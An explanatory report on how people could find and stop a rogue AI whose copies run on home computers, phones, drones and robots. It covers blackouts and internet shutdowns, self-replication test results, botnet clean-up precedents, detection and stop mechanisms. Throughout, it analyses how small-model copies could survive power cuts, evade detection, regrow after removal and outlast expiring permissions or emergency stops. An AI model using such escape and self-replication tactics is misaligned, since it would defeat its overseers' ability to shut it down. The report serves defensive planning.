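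A computer that draws 500 watts uses 12 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, and a 5-watt device uses 0.12. The table compares these with larger machines. It assumes that a home battery stores 12 kWh and that a 400-watt solar panel gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun a day. It ignores losses and everything else in the home that uses power.

| Equipment | Power | Energy per day | Time on one home battery | Solar panels needed |
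|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre | 300 MW | 7.2 million kWh | 0.14 seconds | 4.5 million |
| Server with a large model | 10 kW | 240 kWh | 72 minutes | 150 |
| Gaming computer | 500 W | 12 kWh | 1 day | 8 |
| Laptop | 50 W | 1.2 kWh | 10 days | 1 |
| Phone or similar device | 5 W | 0.12 kWh | 100 days | Less than a tenth of one |

A 300-megawatt data centre can run on its generators, but they would burn about 1.8 million litres of diesel a day. Authorities could easily find and stop the roughly 50 tanker loads needed to deliver it. A small petrol generator can run a gaming computer on about 10 litres a day. The owner could manage that for a week, but would find it much harder for months when petrol stations also have no power.

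Solar panels need no fuel, but many homes with them would still lose power if the grid were cut. Ordinary rooftop systems switch off during a blackout so that they don't send electricity into lines that repair crews are working on. To keep running, a home needs equipment that can separate it from the grid, usually with a battery. Eight panels are also too few to run a gaming computer around the clock in a northern winter, when a panel may get the equivalent of only one hour of full sun a day. The owner could still run the model for a few hours a day, which would be enough for some tasks.

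A laptop may be better than a gaming computer for keeping a model running through a blackout. The laptop described earlier could run its 31B model on one or two solar panels in good weather. A phone could run a smaller model all day on a 30-watt panel small enough to carry. In a long blackout, copies on the least powerful hardware are therefore the most likely to keep running.

Power cuts are much more effective against a large model split between computers in different homes, since every computer running part of it needs electricity. Mobile phone masts usually have only a few hours of battery power, so a long blackout also cuts off most people's internet.

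A blackout reduces how much work the copies of a small model can do, but it does not stop them all. If 10,000 gaming computers are each running a copy and 1% have backup power, 100 copies keep running, and the other 9,900 can resume when the power returns.

### What disconnection costs people

In Gruetzemacher's plan for responding to a rogue AI, authorities escalate only when a lesser measure isn't enough, so they would cut networks before shutting down power. He would reserve a widespread power shutdown for an AI that was about to take control from humanity, because losing medical care, food and water would probably harm billions of people. That estimate is a judgement, since nobody has ever cut power worldwide, but smaller outages give some idea of the harm.

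Egypt's internet shutdown in 2011 lasted five days. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, not counting losses in businesses such as tourism. People now depend on the internet for much more. In July 2022, a routing error took down the Canadian provider Rogers for about a day, affecting more than 12 million customers. Debit payments failed across the country, and some people couldn't reach emergency services.

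The Rogers failure also shows how an internet cut could hinder the people fighting a rogue AI. In the first hours, many Rogers staff couldn't contact one another because they depended on the network they were trying to repair. Vermeer points out that an internet shutdown would only contain an AI, and that people would then have to coordinate its eradication without the internet.

Blackouts can kill people within days. In August 2003 a grid failure cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most of New York City had power again in little more than a day, but the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths there.

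Longer blackouts are worse. A survey led by Harvard researchers found that after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the average household went 84 days without electricity between the storm and the end of the year. Families attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care. The hurricane also blocked roads and damaged hospitals, so the blackout wasn't the only cause. But Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and repair crews from places that still had power, and in a worldwide shutdown there would be no such places.

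The main reply is that governments could prepare. Gruetzemacher suggests making food and medicine supplies more robust and adding backup power. He argues that leaders would also be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they knew the harm would be manageable. These preparations would help in storms and wars too, so they are worth considering even for people who think a rogue AI is unlikely.

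Partial cuts can also do less harm. During protests in November 2019, Iran blocked almost all foreign internet traffic for about a week, but many banks and government websites kept working over a domestic network that the country had spent years building. The shutdown was not humane, since security forces killed hundreds of protesters while the country was offline, but it shows that a prepared country can cut its foreign connections and keep some essential services. However, copies of an AI inside the country could still have used the domestic network.

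A speed limit would be gentler still. If providers limited each home to 1 megabit per second, people could still make calls, pay for things and read the news. A terabyte-sized model would take three months to copy, which might give investigators enough time to find it. However, anyone could still copy a 5-gigabyte model overnight.

Partial power cuts have the same weakness. If a grid operator gave each district electricity for 12 hours a day, hospitals could make their generator fuel last twice as long, and most gaming computers would do half as much work. But a phone could charge while the power was on and run from a small power bank for the rest of the day, so the AI copy on it would lose no time.

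Cutting the internet and power in one region works best when authorities know where the AI is. If all the copies are in one city, the cut harms its residents, and people elsewhere can send help. If copies on small devices could be anywhere, a regional cut misses those outside the region, and a worldwide cut has to last until people find the remaining copies.

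## Finding and removing copies on ordinary computers

An internet or power cut gives people time to look for the remaining copies of a rogue AI, but they would mostly be searching computers that belong to someone else. If people downloaded the copies, there are about as many as people chose to make, but if the AI can break into computers and install itself, the number can grow during the search.

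### Tests of self-replication

Self-replication means a model puts a working copy of its weights and the software that runs them onto another machine. Researchers can't responsibly let a model try this on the open internet, so they use closed networks or test the separate skills it would need.

The longest record of models' performance on self-replication tests is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute built 20 tests, called RepliBench, and used 11 of them to compare models over time. Those 11 cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it running there. Tasks in the full set include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed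 60%.

The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary computers, because an AI that breaks into a laptop doesn't have to rent computing power but still has to install a copy and keep it running.

AISI warns that its tasks are simplified. Outside the laboratory, a model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four 13% of the time. AISI judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

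Other research from early 2025 was divided. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate themselves, including some with only 14B parameters. In its first paper on RepliBench, AISI concluded that models still fell short. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded both studies and called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two conflict. Pan's team ran a few fairly complete scenarios and AISI ran many single tasks, but neither showed a model replicating for long against realistic obstacles. The grade reflects the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of autonomous replication, and covers only systems available by mid-2025.

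In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a more complete test of the process. It put models in a controlled network and told them to find weaknesses, break into another computer and install a copy there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with about 5% for Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. Claude has no access to its own weights, so it installed Alibaba's open Qwen model instead. Any further spread would depend on how well Qwen breaks into computers.

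Palisade had also planted the weaknesses deliberately. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert outside the project, who compares such test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the results would look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He adds that malware has copied itself between computers for decades, but that as far as he knows, nobody has yet done this with a locally run language model outside a laboratory.

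The tests Anthropic announced in October 2026 are the most relevant to small hardware. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish, though in simplified tests with some security steps removed. It also reports that models with fewer than 30B parameters could replicate but struggled to complete the entire process. GLM-5.2, an open model, is too large for a gaming card, and the models that do fit are among those that struggled.

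This may not last. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports Anthropic's warning that free models may be months away from spreading by themselves across gadgets such as smart TVs and ovens. The warning calls for some caution because Anthropic competes with the developers of free models. Many cheap TV boxes also have only 2 to 4 gigabytes of memory, so they can hold a model of a few billion parameters at most, much smaller than the 30B limit in Anthropic's tests. But their security is poor. In 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of more than 10 million hijacked devices running uncertified versions of Android. Some of the devices already had the malware on them when they left the factory.

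### METR's scenario, two years later

A model that can copy itself once may not be able to sustain a population of copies. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Vermeer and Barnett and colleagues both cite, describes how such a population might arise. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes wrote it in November 2024 for METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do. In their scenario, a model's weights leave its developer's control and copies start to run with no one overseeing them. The copies make money, for example through online fraud, and spend it on computing power for more copies. Eventually they run in so many places that the authorities can't shut them all down. Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale.

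Since then, capable enough models have become easier to get. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the scenario can now begin without a theft or an escape. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents also broke into a real company, although the agents' models never left OpenAI's computers.

Smaller models can also reduce the money that rogue copies need. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, copies would have to earn $384 a day to run a server with eight data-centre chips. A copy on a hijacked gaming computer doesn't have to earn anything to run, because the owner pays for the electricity. Several of the defences that Barnett and colleagues list depend on the copies needing money and rented computers. They suggest that cloud companies, financial services and websites for freelance work should check customers' identities, or at least that customers are human. Such checks would do little about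 a model on someone's home computer. Their other suggestions would still help, such as finding and fixing security flaws in advance and running campaigns to persuade people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems.

In METR's scenario, no one is in charge of the copies, but experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* are more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking. This could be worse for anyone trying to remove the copies, since a criminal can start again after a clean-up.

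### What botnet clean-ups achieved

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely. Botnets offer the best measurements of how hard it is to remove unwanted software from many private machines, because police forces and companies have tried it repeatedly. The table compares three attempts.

| Botnet | Infected computers | How removal worked | Legal authority | Time taken | What was left |
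|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Several million in 2009 | Security companies and internet registries cut the worm off from its controllers; owners had to clean their own machines | Mostly voluntary cooperation | Unfinished after six years | Nearly 1 million computers |
| Emotet | 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 | Police seized the servers and sent out an update that deleted the malware | Court orders in several countries | Three months from seizure to deletion | Few copies, but its operators rebuilt it |
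| PlugX, in the United States | About 4,300 cleaned | The FBI sent the malware its own built-in delete command | Nine federal warrants | Five months, ending in January 2025 | Unknown; offline machines and USB sticks were out of reach |

Removal can be slow when it depends on owners, as it did with the Conficker worm. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw a month before the worm appeared, but many people never installed it. Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied the infections that remained in 2015. They found that national campaigns to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference, and that Conficker was disappearing more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP. These findings may be too pessimistic a guide to an emergency, because Conficker's controllers had abandoned it by then and some internet providers may have decided that a harmless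 botnet wasn't worth calling customers about.

The Emotet and PlugX operations were much faster because both programs contacted a server and carried out the commands it sent. Once the police controlled the server, they could use it to make the malware delete itself. A small model can run without instructions from a server, and a rogue AI may not have a delete command or follow one. If its copies did coordinate through a shared server, seizing that server would be a good first step, since its records might list the machines running them.

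Emotet returned in November 2021, seven months after the deletion, when its operators began installing a new version on computers that already had other malware. By March 2022 the security company Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 infected machines. The police had removed nearly every copy of the program but had not caught all the people who could make another. Similarly, anyone who has kept the file of an open-weight model can make more copies, even without knowing how to create the model.

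The legal authority for these operations would also be harder to extend to AI. The warrants in the PlugX case covered only computers in the United States, although a French security company had seen infected machines contact the server from about 170 countries. The computers' owners were victims who presumably wanted the malware gone. A person who downloaded a model on purpose may want to keep it, and a judge would need a reason to let the police delete a file that was legal to download.

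An AI can run on fewer computers than ordinary malware can, because it needs more memory. Ordinary malware can be a smaller file than a photograph and runs on almost anything, including old laptops and security cameras. If only 2% of the machines in a botnet of 100,000 had enough memory for a 32B model, the AI could run on 2,000 of them.

### The arithmetic of incomplete removal

Suppose an AI has spread to 100,000 computers and a clean-up removes 99% of the copies. That leaves 1,000. If the remaining copies double in number every week, the time until the total is back to 100,000 is:

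*weeks to regrow = log₂(copies before ÷ copies left)*

For 1,000 copies, this is log₂(100), or about 6.6 weeks. The table shows how little a more thorough clean-up adds.

| Share removed | Copies left | Weeks until there are 100,000 again |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 10.0 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 13.3 |

Each tenfold improvement in the first clean-up gains another 3.3 weeks, but continuing to remove copies afterward is more useful. If the copies double each week and people then remove more than half of them, the number shrinks. Removing 60% each week multiplies the total by 0.8, so 1,000 copies take about 31 weeks to disappear. At 90% a week, they are gone in about five. Conficker declined much more slowly. If it peaked at 8 million computers and fell to 1 million over six years, it halved about every two years.

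No one has measured how fast an AI would spread between real computers, so the weekly doubling is an assumption. Palisade's public simulator extrapolates from the success rates in Palisade's own test, which used the soft targets that O'Reilly criticises. Emotet's return gives a rough idea of what is possible. Black Lotus Labs counted 130,000 machines after four months, and weekly doubling from a single machine would produce about 131,000 in 17 weeks. But Emotet started on many machines at once, and people were running it.

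A limited supply of suitable computers slows regrowth only modestly. If there are only 150,000, and growth slows in proportion as they fill up, the AI needs 8.2 weeks to get from 1,000 copies back to 100,000, instead of 6.6. Fixing the flaw that let it in works much better. If owners update all but 20,000 of those computers during the clean-up, the AI can't get back to 100,000 without finding another flaw. A model that is good at hacking might find one, unlike an ordinary worm, which has only the methods its author gave it.

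The copies that survive a clean-up may also be unusual. Some escape because their computers are switched off or disconnected, and they won't spread until those computers are back online. Others may survive because they are on machines that nobody maintains, which are also the easiest to infect again. If people are keeping copies deliberately, the number may stay at 1,000 instead of doubling, however often the police repeat the operation.

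### How visible a copy would be

A language model is much easier to notice than ordinary malware. O'Reilly says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every computer an AI breaks into would be so noticeable that a skilled attacker would avoid it. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would take about 11 hours to send that much.

His argument weakens as models shrink. The same connection can send a 4B model's 2-gigabyte file in 13 minutes, and game updates are often larger than that. Anthropic's tests suggest that models this small are still poor at replicating. So no model is currently both good at spreading and easy to miss, but that will gradually change as small models improve.

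A running model also uses a lot of power. A gaming computer that runs one around the clock uses more electricity than a typical British home. Its fans are loud and it warms the room. On a phone, a model that draws 5 watts would empty a 15-watt-hour battery in three hours. An owner who wasn't expecting any of this would probably suspect something.

But owners often overlook such signs. In 2018 the security company Proofpoint described Smominru, a botnet that had secretly used more than 526,000 Windows machines to mine cryptocurrency, which keeps a processor busy, as running a model does. Many were servers, where no one hears the fans. An electricity company would also have trouble spotting a model by its power use, because gaming, mining and charging an electric car can all use as much power or more.

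The main difficulty in finding rogue copies is that people also run AI lawfully on their own computers. Suppose a country has 5 million computers running models for ordinary reasons and another 10,000 with a copy of the rogue AI. A detector that recognises 99% of running models would flag about 4.96 million computers, and only one in 500 of those would have the rogue AI. If the flagged computers then went through a second test that recognises 99% of rogue copies and wrongly flags 1% of innocent owners, it would find about 9,800 copies but also flag 49,500 innocent people. About five out of six searches would be of the wrong home.

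If investigators have the rogue AI's weights, a better test would be to have antivirus software compare them with the files on a disk. An exact match is nearly conclusive. This helps most when the weights come from a closed model that no one outside the company should have. If the rogue AI is an open model that millions of people have downloaded, an exact match doesn't show what a particular copy has been doing. People also publish many altered versions of popular models, so no list of files would be complete.

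A copy's network traffic may reveal it more reliably than its size or power use, though an inactive copy produces none. An AI that attacks other computers sends traffic that their owners can trace, and Barnett and colleagues suggest locating rogue systems by their internet addresses, perhaps using tools that recognise AI-written text. But they think tracking down rogue systems could be "very difficult or effectively impossible" if the copies are on consumer hardware. A company with security staff has a reasonable chance of noticing the traffic, but hardly anyone monitors a home network.

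Governments don't appear to be ready for such a search. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four exercises at RAND in which the players acted as senior US security officials during a massive cyberattack. A week into the simulated crisis, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and were spreading worldwide. Many concluded that current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be almost impossible. They wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and said that the United States hadn't done the thinking needed for one. The government would also have to rely on the owners of the affected networks for information. An exercise can't show whether a search would fail, but the players had noticed a real gap. They couldn't choose a response until they knew who was behind the attack,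 because the options for a foreign government and for a rogue AI were incompatible.

### Using AI to remove AI

If people can't search millions of computers themselves, they might use software to do it. Vermeer considers two such tools that would spread from machine to machine the way the rogue AI does. He thinks they are more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative.

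The tool Vermeer calls "digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power on pointless calculations, leaving little for the rogue AI. It wouldn't attack the AI directly, but it would have to break into new systems and change itself quickly enough to keep up with the AI's countermeasures. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch for use after the crisis, but notes that the AI might discover it and use it first.

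On small hardware, this tool would harm people about as much as it harms the AI. To keep a model from running on a phone, the vermin would have to take up nearly all of the phone's capacity, and the owner couldn't use it to call an ambulance. They would also have to do this on every phone that might hold a copy, most of which don't. The model's file would remain on the phone, so the vermin would contain the model only while they kept running.

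Vermeer's other tool, the "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI on each machine and delete it. It could have a big advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have only what it could steal. But it would need to be good enough at hacking to beat a capable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. Restrictions that keep it safe could make it too slow or too cautious to win, but without them it might go rogue too.

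A small precedent is Welchia, a worm released in August 2003 that broke into computers, removed another worm called Blaster, and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw that both had used. It removed Blaster from many machines, but it also produced so much traffic that it disrupted large networks, including the one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its author failed to foresee this disruption even though Welchia was a simple program with a single well-defined target.

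A hunter would also have as much trouble as a human investigator telling a rogue copy from a lawful one, but would make mistakes much faster. If it deleted every copy of a popular open model, it would destroy the files of millions of people who had done nothing wrong. It also couldn't reach offline computers. Vermeer suggests sending in the AI tools first and then shutting down the internet to stop any remaining copies from spreading, but after the shutdown the hunter couldn't go back for the copies it missed.

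An AI that searches for copies could instead run only with the computer owner's permission. Microsoft has distributed a tool that removes common malware through Windows updates since 2005, and antivirus companies can already delete files on their customers' computers. An AI that worked through these channels wouldn't have to break into computers or copy itself, so people could control it much more closely. It would miss computers that don't receive updates or whose owners refuse it, and these probably include the computers of most people who are keeping a copy on purpose.

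## AI running inside drones, robots and other machines

A copy of a model inside a drone or a robot can move things itself, while a copy on a laptop can affect the physical world only through the network or a person. Because the model and the motors are in the same machine, cutting the data link doesn't stop the model from running the motors.

Designers decide what a machine does when it loses its link to its operator. Most consumer drones hover, land or fly back to where they started. Armies often want a drone to carry on, because an enemy will try to cut the link.

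### Drones that keep going when jammed

Many attack drones in the war in Ukraine are small quadcopters that a pilot flies by watching live video. Jammers can drown out the radio signal, which also fades when the drone descends behind trees or a hill, so pilots often lose the picture in the last few hundred metres. A small computer on the drone can steer it over that distance without the pilot. Once the pilot has found a target and marked it on the screen, the software locates the marked shape in each new video frame, measures how far it has drifted from the centre, and steers the drone to bring the shape back to the centre. A drone flying at 90 kilometres per hour covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds.

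This is a very narrow ability. Some drones also carry a model that recognises types of object, such as trucks, but these models can be tiny. YOLOv8n, a popular general-purpose model, has 3.2 million parameters and takes up about 6 megabytes. A phone-sized language model has over a thousand times as many parameters. An object detector can find a truck in a picture, but it can't read a message, plan a trip to a charger or copy itself to another machine. These drones show that a machine can finish a task without a link, but they don't show that a generally capable AI can fit inside one.

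Some drones can withstand jamming without AI. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unroll kilometres of optical fibre behind them, so the pilot keeps full control through a cable that jammers cannot affect.

Most evidence about how well onboard guidance works comes from people with a stake in it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that the guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 to expect a hit rate of around 80%. No public trial seems to have compared the same crews flying the same drones with and without the guidance.

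The evidence about drones in general is better. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone team there, counted hits in 43% of its sorties. Onboard guidance could at best roughly double the success of a skilled team that already hits 43% of the time, but it could help a novice far more. The improvement from 10–20% to 70–80% may therefore describe less skilled crews.

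The strongest independent evidence for onboard control comes from drone racing. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, using only onboard sensors and computing. The network that steered it had two layers of 128 units, which works out at roughly 20,000 parameters, and a separate network detected the gates. But Swift could only race, had practised that exact course in simulation, and couldn't recover from a crash.

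The computers on some drones could hold much more than their present software. Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U drone in 2025 and reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module for robots. The smaller Orin modules have 4 to 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for a language model with 4 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. The agency also claimed that the V2U can search for and choose targets on its own, but it published no test of how often the drone chooses correctly.

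### Robots that work without a network

Robots that do tasks such as folding clothes usually use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. In June 2025, Google DeepMind introduced one that runs on the robot itself. It works without a data network and can unzip bags and fold clothes, according to *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025). On seven tasks, including zipping a lunch box and pouring salad dressing, it succeeded about 68% of the time after training on fewer than 100 examples. The larger Gemini Robotics model succeeded 80% of the time.

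Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 came out in July 2026. The previous version had learned on one type of two-armed robot and then adapted to two others. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the new version can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. The model's technical summary, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), compares the two versions on robots that were new to both. The new version scored 53% on the SO101, a cheap hobby arm, and the old one scored 7%. On a robot from Dexmate, the scores were 76% and 33%.

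The table lists these results alongside those of Google DeepMind's larger models. The figures for Gemini Robotics 2 come from Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, and the factory result comes from IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*. The tasks differ, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Google DeepMind or its partners ran all the tests.

| Model | Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
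| On-Device 2 | SO101 | Average over test tasks | 53% |
| On-Device 2 | Dexmate | Average over test tasks | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Apollo humanoid | Picking objects up from the floor | 46% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Apollo humanoid | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Apollo humanoid | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Apollo 2 humanoid | Sorting car parts at Mercedes-Benz plants | 96% |

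The factory robots did one repetitive job, moving metal brackets from a supply bin to a tray in the order the production line needed them. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the best robot model in the table in November 2026, describing it as Google DeepMind's most capable of its kind. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that this model runs on cloud servers, so cutting the network would stop it from controlling anything, while the offline model could continue.

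Google DeepMind has tested the offline model mainly on two-armed robots that stand in one place. The model struggles with robots that have many joints and with tasks unlike those it was trained on. Its only output is movement, so it can't write code or send a message. Google DeepMind builds the model from Gemma, its family of small models, but doesn't say how large the model is or what computer it runs on. Only selected testers have access to it.

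Other developers have published robot models that anyone can download. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, released the weights of its π0 model in February 2025. The model has 3.3 billion parameters and runs on one gaming graphics card. SmolVLA, from Hugging Face, has 450 million parameters, so its weights take up less than a gigabyte at 16 bits per parameter.

Taking a robot offline can also remove some of its protection. Google DeepMind recommends pairing the movement model with a reasoning model that checks whether an instruction is dangerous. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can stop a robot when someone comes too close, Parada writes, but developers reach it through Google's online services. If a robot depends on that service and someone cuts its connection, it loses the reasoning model but keeps the movement model. A robot designed to halt whenever the reasoning model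 is missing would avoid this.

Cutting the internet wouldn't necessarily stop robots from infecting one another. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An infected robot could use the flaw to take over others within radio range. Unitree can fix a flaw like this, but the fix has to reach each robot.

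In Smith and colleagues' "Robot Insurgency" exercises, the rogue AI had far better machines to work with. RAND describes it as controlling robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. A humanoid that can screw in a light bulb about one time in three is far from able to maintain a power station, but it can still hurt someone standing next to it. An attack drone can do serious harm even if it works only once.

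### High-power microwave weapons

Jamming disrupts a drone's radio link, so it does little to a drone that no longer needs one. A high-power microwave weapon can still stop such a drone because it targets the electronics. It works like a small-scale HEMP, but uses a directional antenna instead of a nuclear explosion. The microwaves enter through the drone's antennas, or through gaps in its case and along its wiring, and induce voltages that can make a chip malfunction or burn it out. Wavelengths of 10 to 30 centimetres are effective because many of a small drone's wires are about that long.

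*High Power Microwave Weapons*, an older US military study, distinguishes weapons that emit continuous beams from those that fire in pulses. It describes continuous beams as covering a wide area and working against small electronics such as drones. Several recent anti-drone weapons also use pulses, and they can fire again immediately, unlike a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) weapon.

A flying drone is an unusually easy target for a microwave weapon because its computer makes constant small corrections to keep it in the air. If the computer restarts, the drone may hit the ground before the computer is running again, whereas a laptop that restarts is out of use for only a minute or two. Tests on drones therefore provide little evidence of how well microwaves would work against other computers that run AI.

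Three public tests give an idea of performance.

| Weapon | Test | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | New Mexico, April 2023 | Effective against a swarm, with no count of drones | US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it |
| Radio-wave weapon from a group led by Thales | Wales, announced April 2025 | Two swarms in one engagement, and over 100 drones across all trials | UK Ministry of Defence, which paid for it |
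| Leonidas | Indiana, August 2025 | 61 of 61 drones, including 49 with one pulse | Epirus, which makes it |

The most impressive number comes from Epirus, which sells the weapon and staged the demonstration. Epirus invited military observers from several countries, which makes an outright false count unlikely. The two official accounts are more modest, but they aren't independent either, since each government was reporting on its own project. None of the three announcements gives enough detail to judge how well a drone with a well-shielded case would withstand these weapons.

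The British ministry gives a range of up to 1 kilometre. Doubling that would take four times the power, because the strength of the field is inversely proportional to distance and rises only with the square root of the power. Walls also shorten the range. If a metal-clad building weakens the microwaves tenfold, as it does a HEMP, the weapon has to come ten times closer, to about 100 metres.

The British figure shows why Vermeer thought microwave weapons would be hard to scale to global reach. A weapon that could fire in every direction to 1 kilometre would cover about 3.1 square kilometres, so covering all the world's land would take:

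*150,000,000 km² ÷ 3.1 km² per weapon = about 48 million weapons*

A single high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) burst produces a strong field over about 30,000 times as much land as one microwave weapon. Microwave weapons make sense for defending an airfield or a power station against incoming drones. They could also disable a known robot that is too dangerous to approach, if people keep their own phones, vehicles and medical devices out of the beam, but they can't search for copies of a model.

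### Stopping the machine itself

Gruetzemacher lists robots among the five kinds of infrastructure a rogue AI would need to operate globally, and his containment measures include disabling or recalling robots. This can be done in several ways, which depend on different people.

| Control | Who must be present or connected | If the owner won't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-stop button | A person within reach of it | Owner can keep people away or bypass the button |
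| Wireless stop | A person in radio range with the matching transmitter | Owner can keep the transmitter or disable the receiver |
| Expiring permission | The machine, to whoever renews it | Owner can replace the part that checks |
| Removable battery | A person who can safely touch the machine | Owner can put in another |
| Recall by update | The machine, to its maker | Owner can keep it offline |
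| Physical recall | The owner, or someone sent to collect it | Owner can keep the machine |

#### Emergency stops

In a traditional industrial emergency stop, a small current holds closed the large switch that powers the motors. Pressing the red button interrupts the small current, a spring opens the large switch, and the motors lose power. A broken wire, the most likely fault, also stops the machine. No software takes part, so a model can't override the button by sending different commands. Many newer machines leave the main power connected and instead use circuits separate from the ordinary software to block the signals that make the motors turn.

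This stop contains the physical danger by preventing the model from moving the arm. The robot's computer usually stays on, so the model keeps running and can still use any network connection. The stop that ER 2 can trigger is different because it works only if a model notices the person and makes the right decision.

Cutting motor power isn't always safe. A robot arm with brakes holds its position, but a two-legged robot falls over and a drone drops onto whatever is below. These machines may need to sit down or land first, which requires working software, so designers often put that job on a separate, simpler controller.

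A wireless stop lets someone halt a robot from a distance. In the safest version, the handset sends a steady signal and the robot stops when it loses that signal, so jamming also stops it. Designers of attack drones instead build them to keep operating when they lose the signal.

Owners sometimes bypass safety equipment, even when it protects them. A 2006 survey by German accident insurers estimated that people had tampered with about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, often because the devices slowed the work. These were mostly guards and interlocks, so the figure for emergency stops may well be lower. Someone who wants to shelter a rogue AI would have a much stronger motive to tamper.

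#### Permissions that expire

Expiring permissions would let an authority control a wireless stop from far away. Gruetzemacher proposes that autonomous robots should need regular cryptographic authorisation from systems that people control, with a check in the hardware or built-in firmware that other software can't override. If the authorisation didn't arrive in time, the robot would stop. He also says that emergency controls in general should leave the system disconnected if they break or an attacker tampers with them. No general system of this kind exists for robots. The proposal resembles the operating licences proposed for data-centre chips, except that a robot may need to stop within seconds.

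The length of the permission determines how far a machine can travel after the authority decides to stop it. A drone with ten minutes left on its permission can fly about 17 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour. A ten-second permission would cut this to under 300 metres, but a brief loss of signal would then bring the drone down. A robot in a warehouse with good wireless coverage could use short permissions. Stopping an ambulance, or a farm machine in a valley with no signal, could be more dangerous than letting it run.

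Armies would reject permissions that have to be renewed in flight, since an enemy could disable their drones by jamming the renewal signal. They might accept a permission that the drone receives before take-off and that lasts for a single mission. This wouldn't stop a drone already in the air, but it could keep anyone who seized stored drones from launching them.

As with chip licences, the check has to be built into the hardware, because owners can alter ordinary software. Russian programmers, for example, have distributed altered software for consumer drones from the Chinese maker DJI that removes the company's flight restrictions. In drones and robots, the check has to be in a part that the motors can't work without, but people who build their own drones can leave out such checks.

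#### Batteries and recalls

Batteries limit mobile machines more reliably than most software does. A small quadcopter usually flies for less than an hour, and a humanoid works for a few hours before it needs to recharge. If people can keep a machine away from chargers and spare batteries, they can wait for it to stop. Removing the battery is faster, but someone has to get close to the machine, which is easy with a robot vacuum but dangerous with a moving humanoid. Some machines are starting to replace their own batteries. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid that does this in about three minutes. It still needs a charged battery from a rack, which people could lock or disconnect from power.

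A maker can recall machines that nobody can reach in person. It can send an update that disables them, if they are online and accept it, or ask owners to send them back. Owners often ignore such requests. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that buyers had returned about 6% of recalled products or had them repaired, though many recalled products were cheap items that people may have thrown away.

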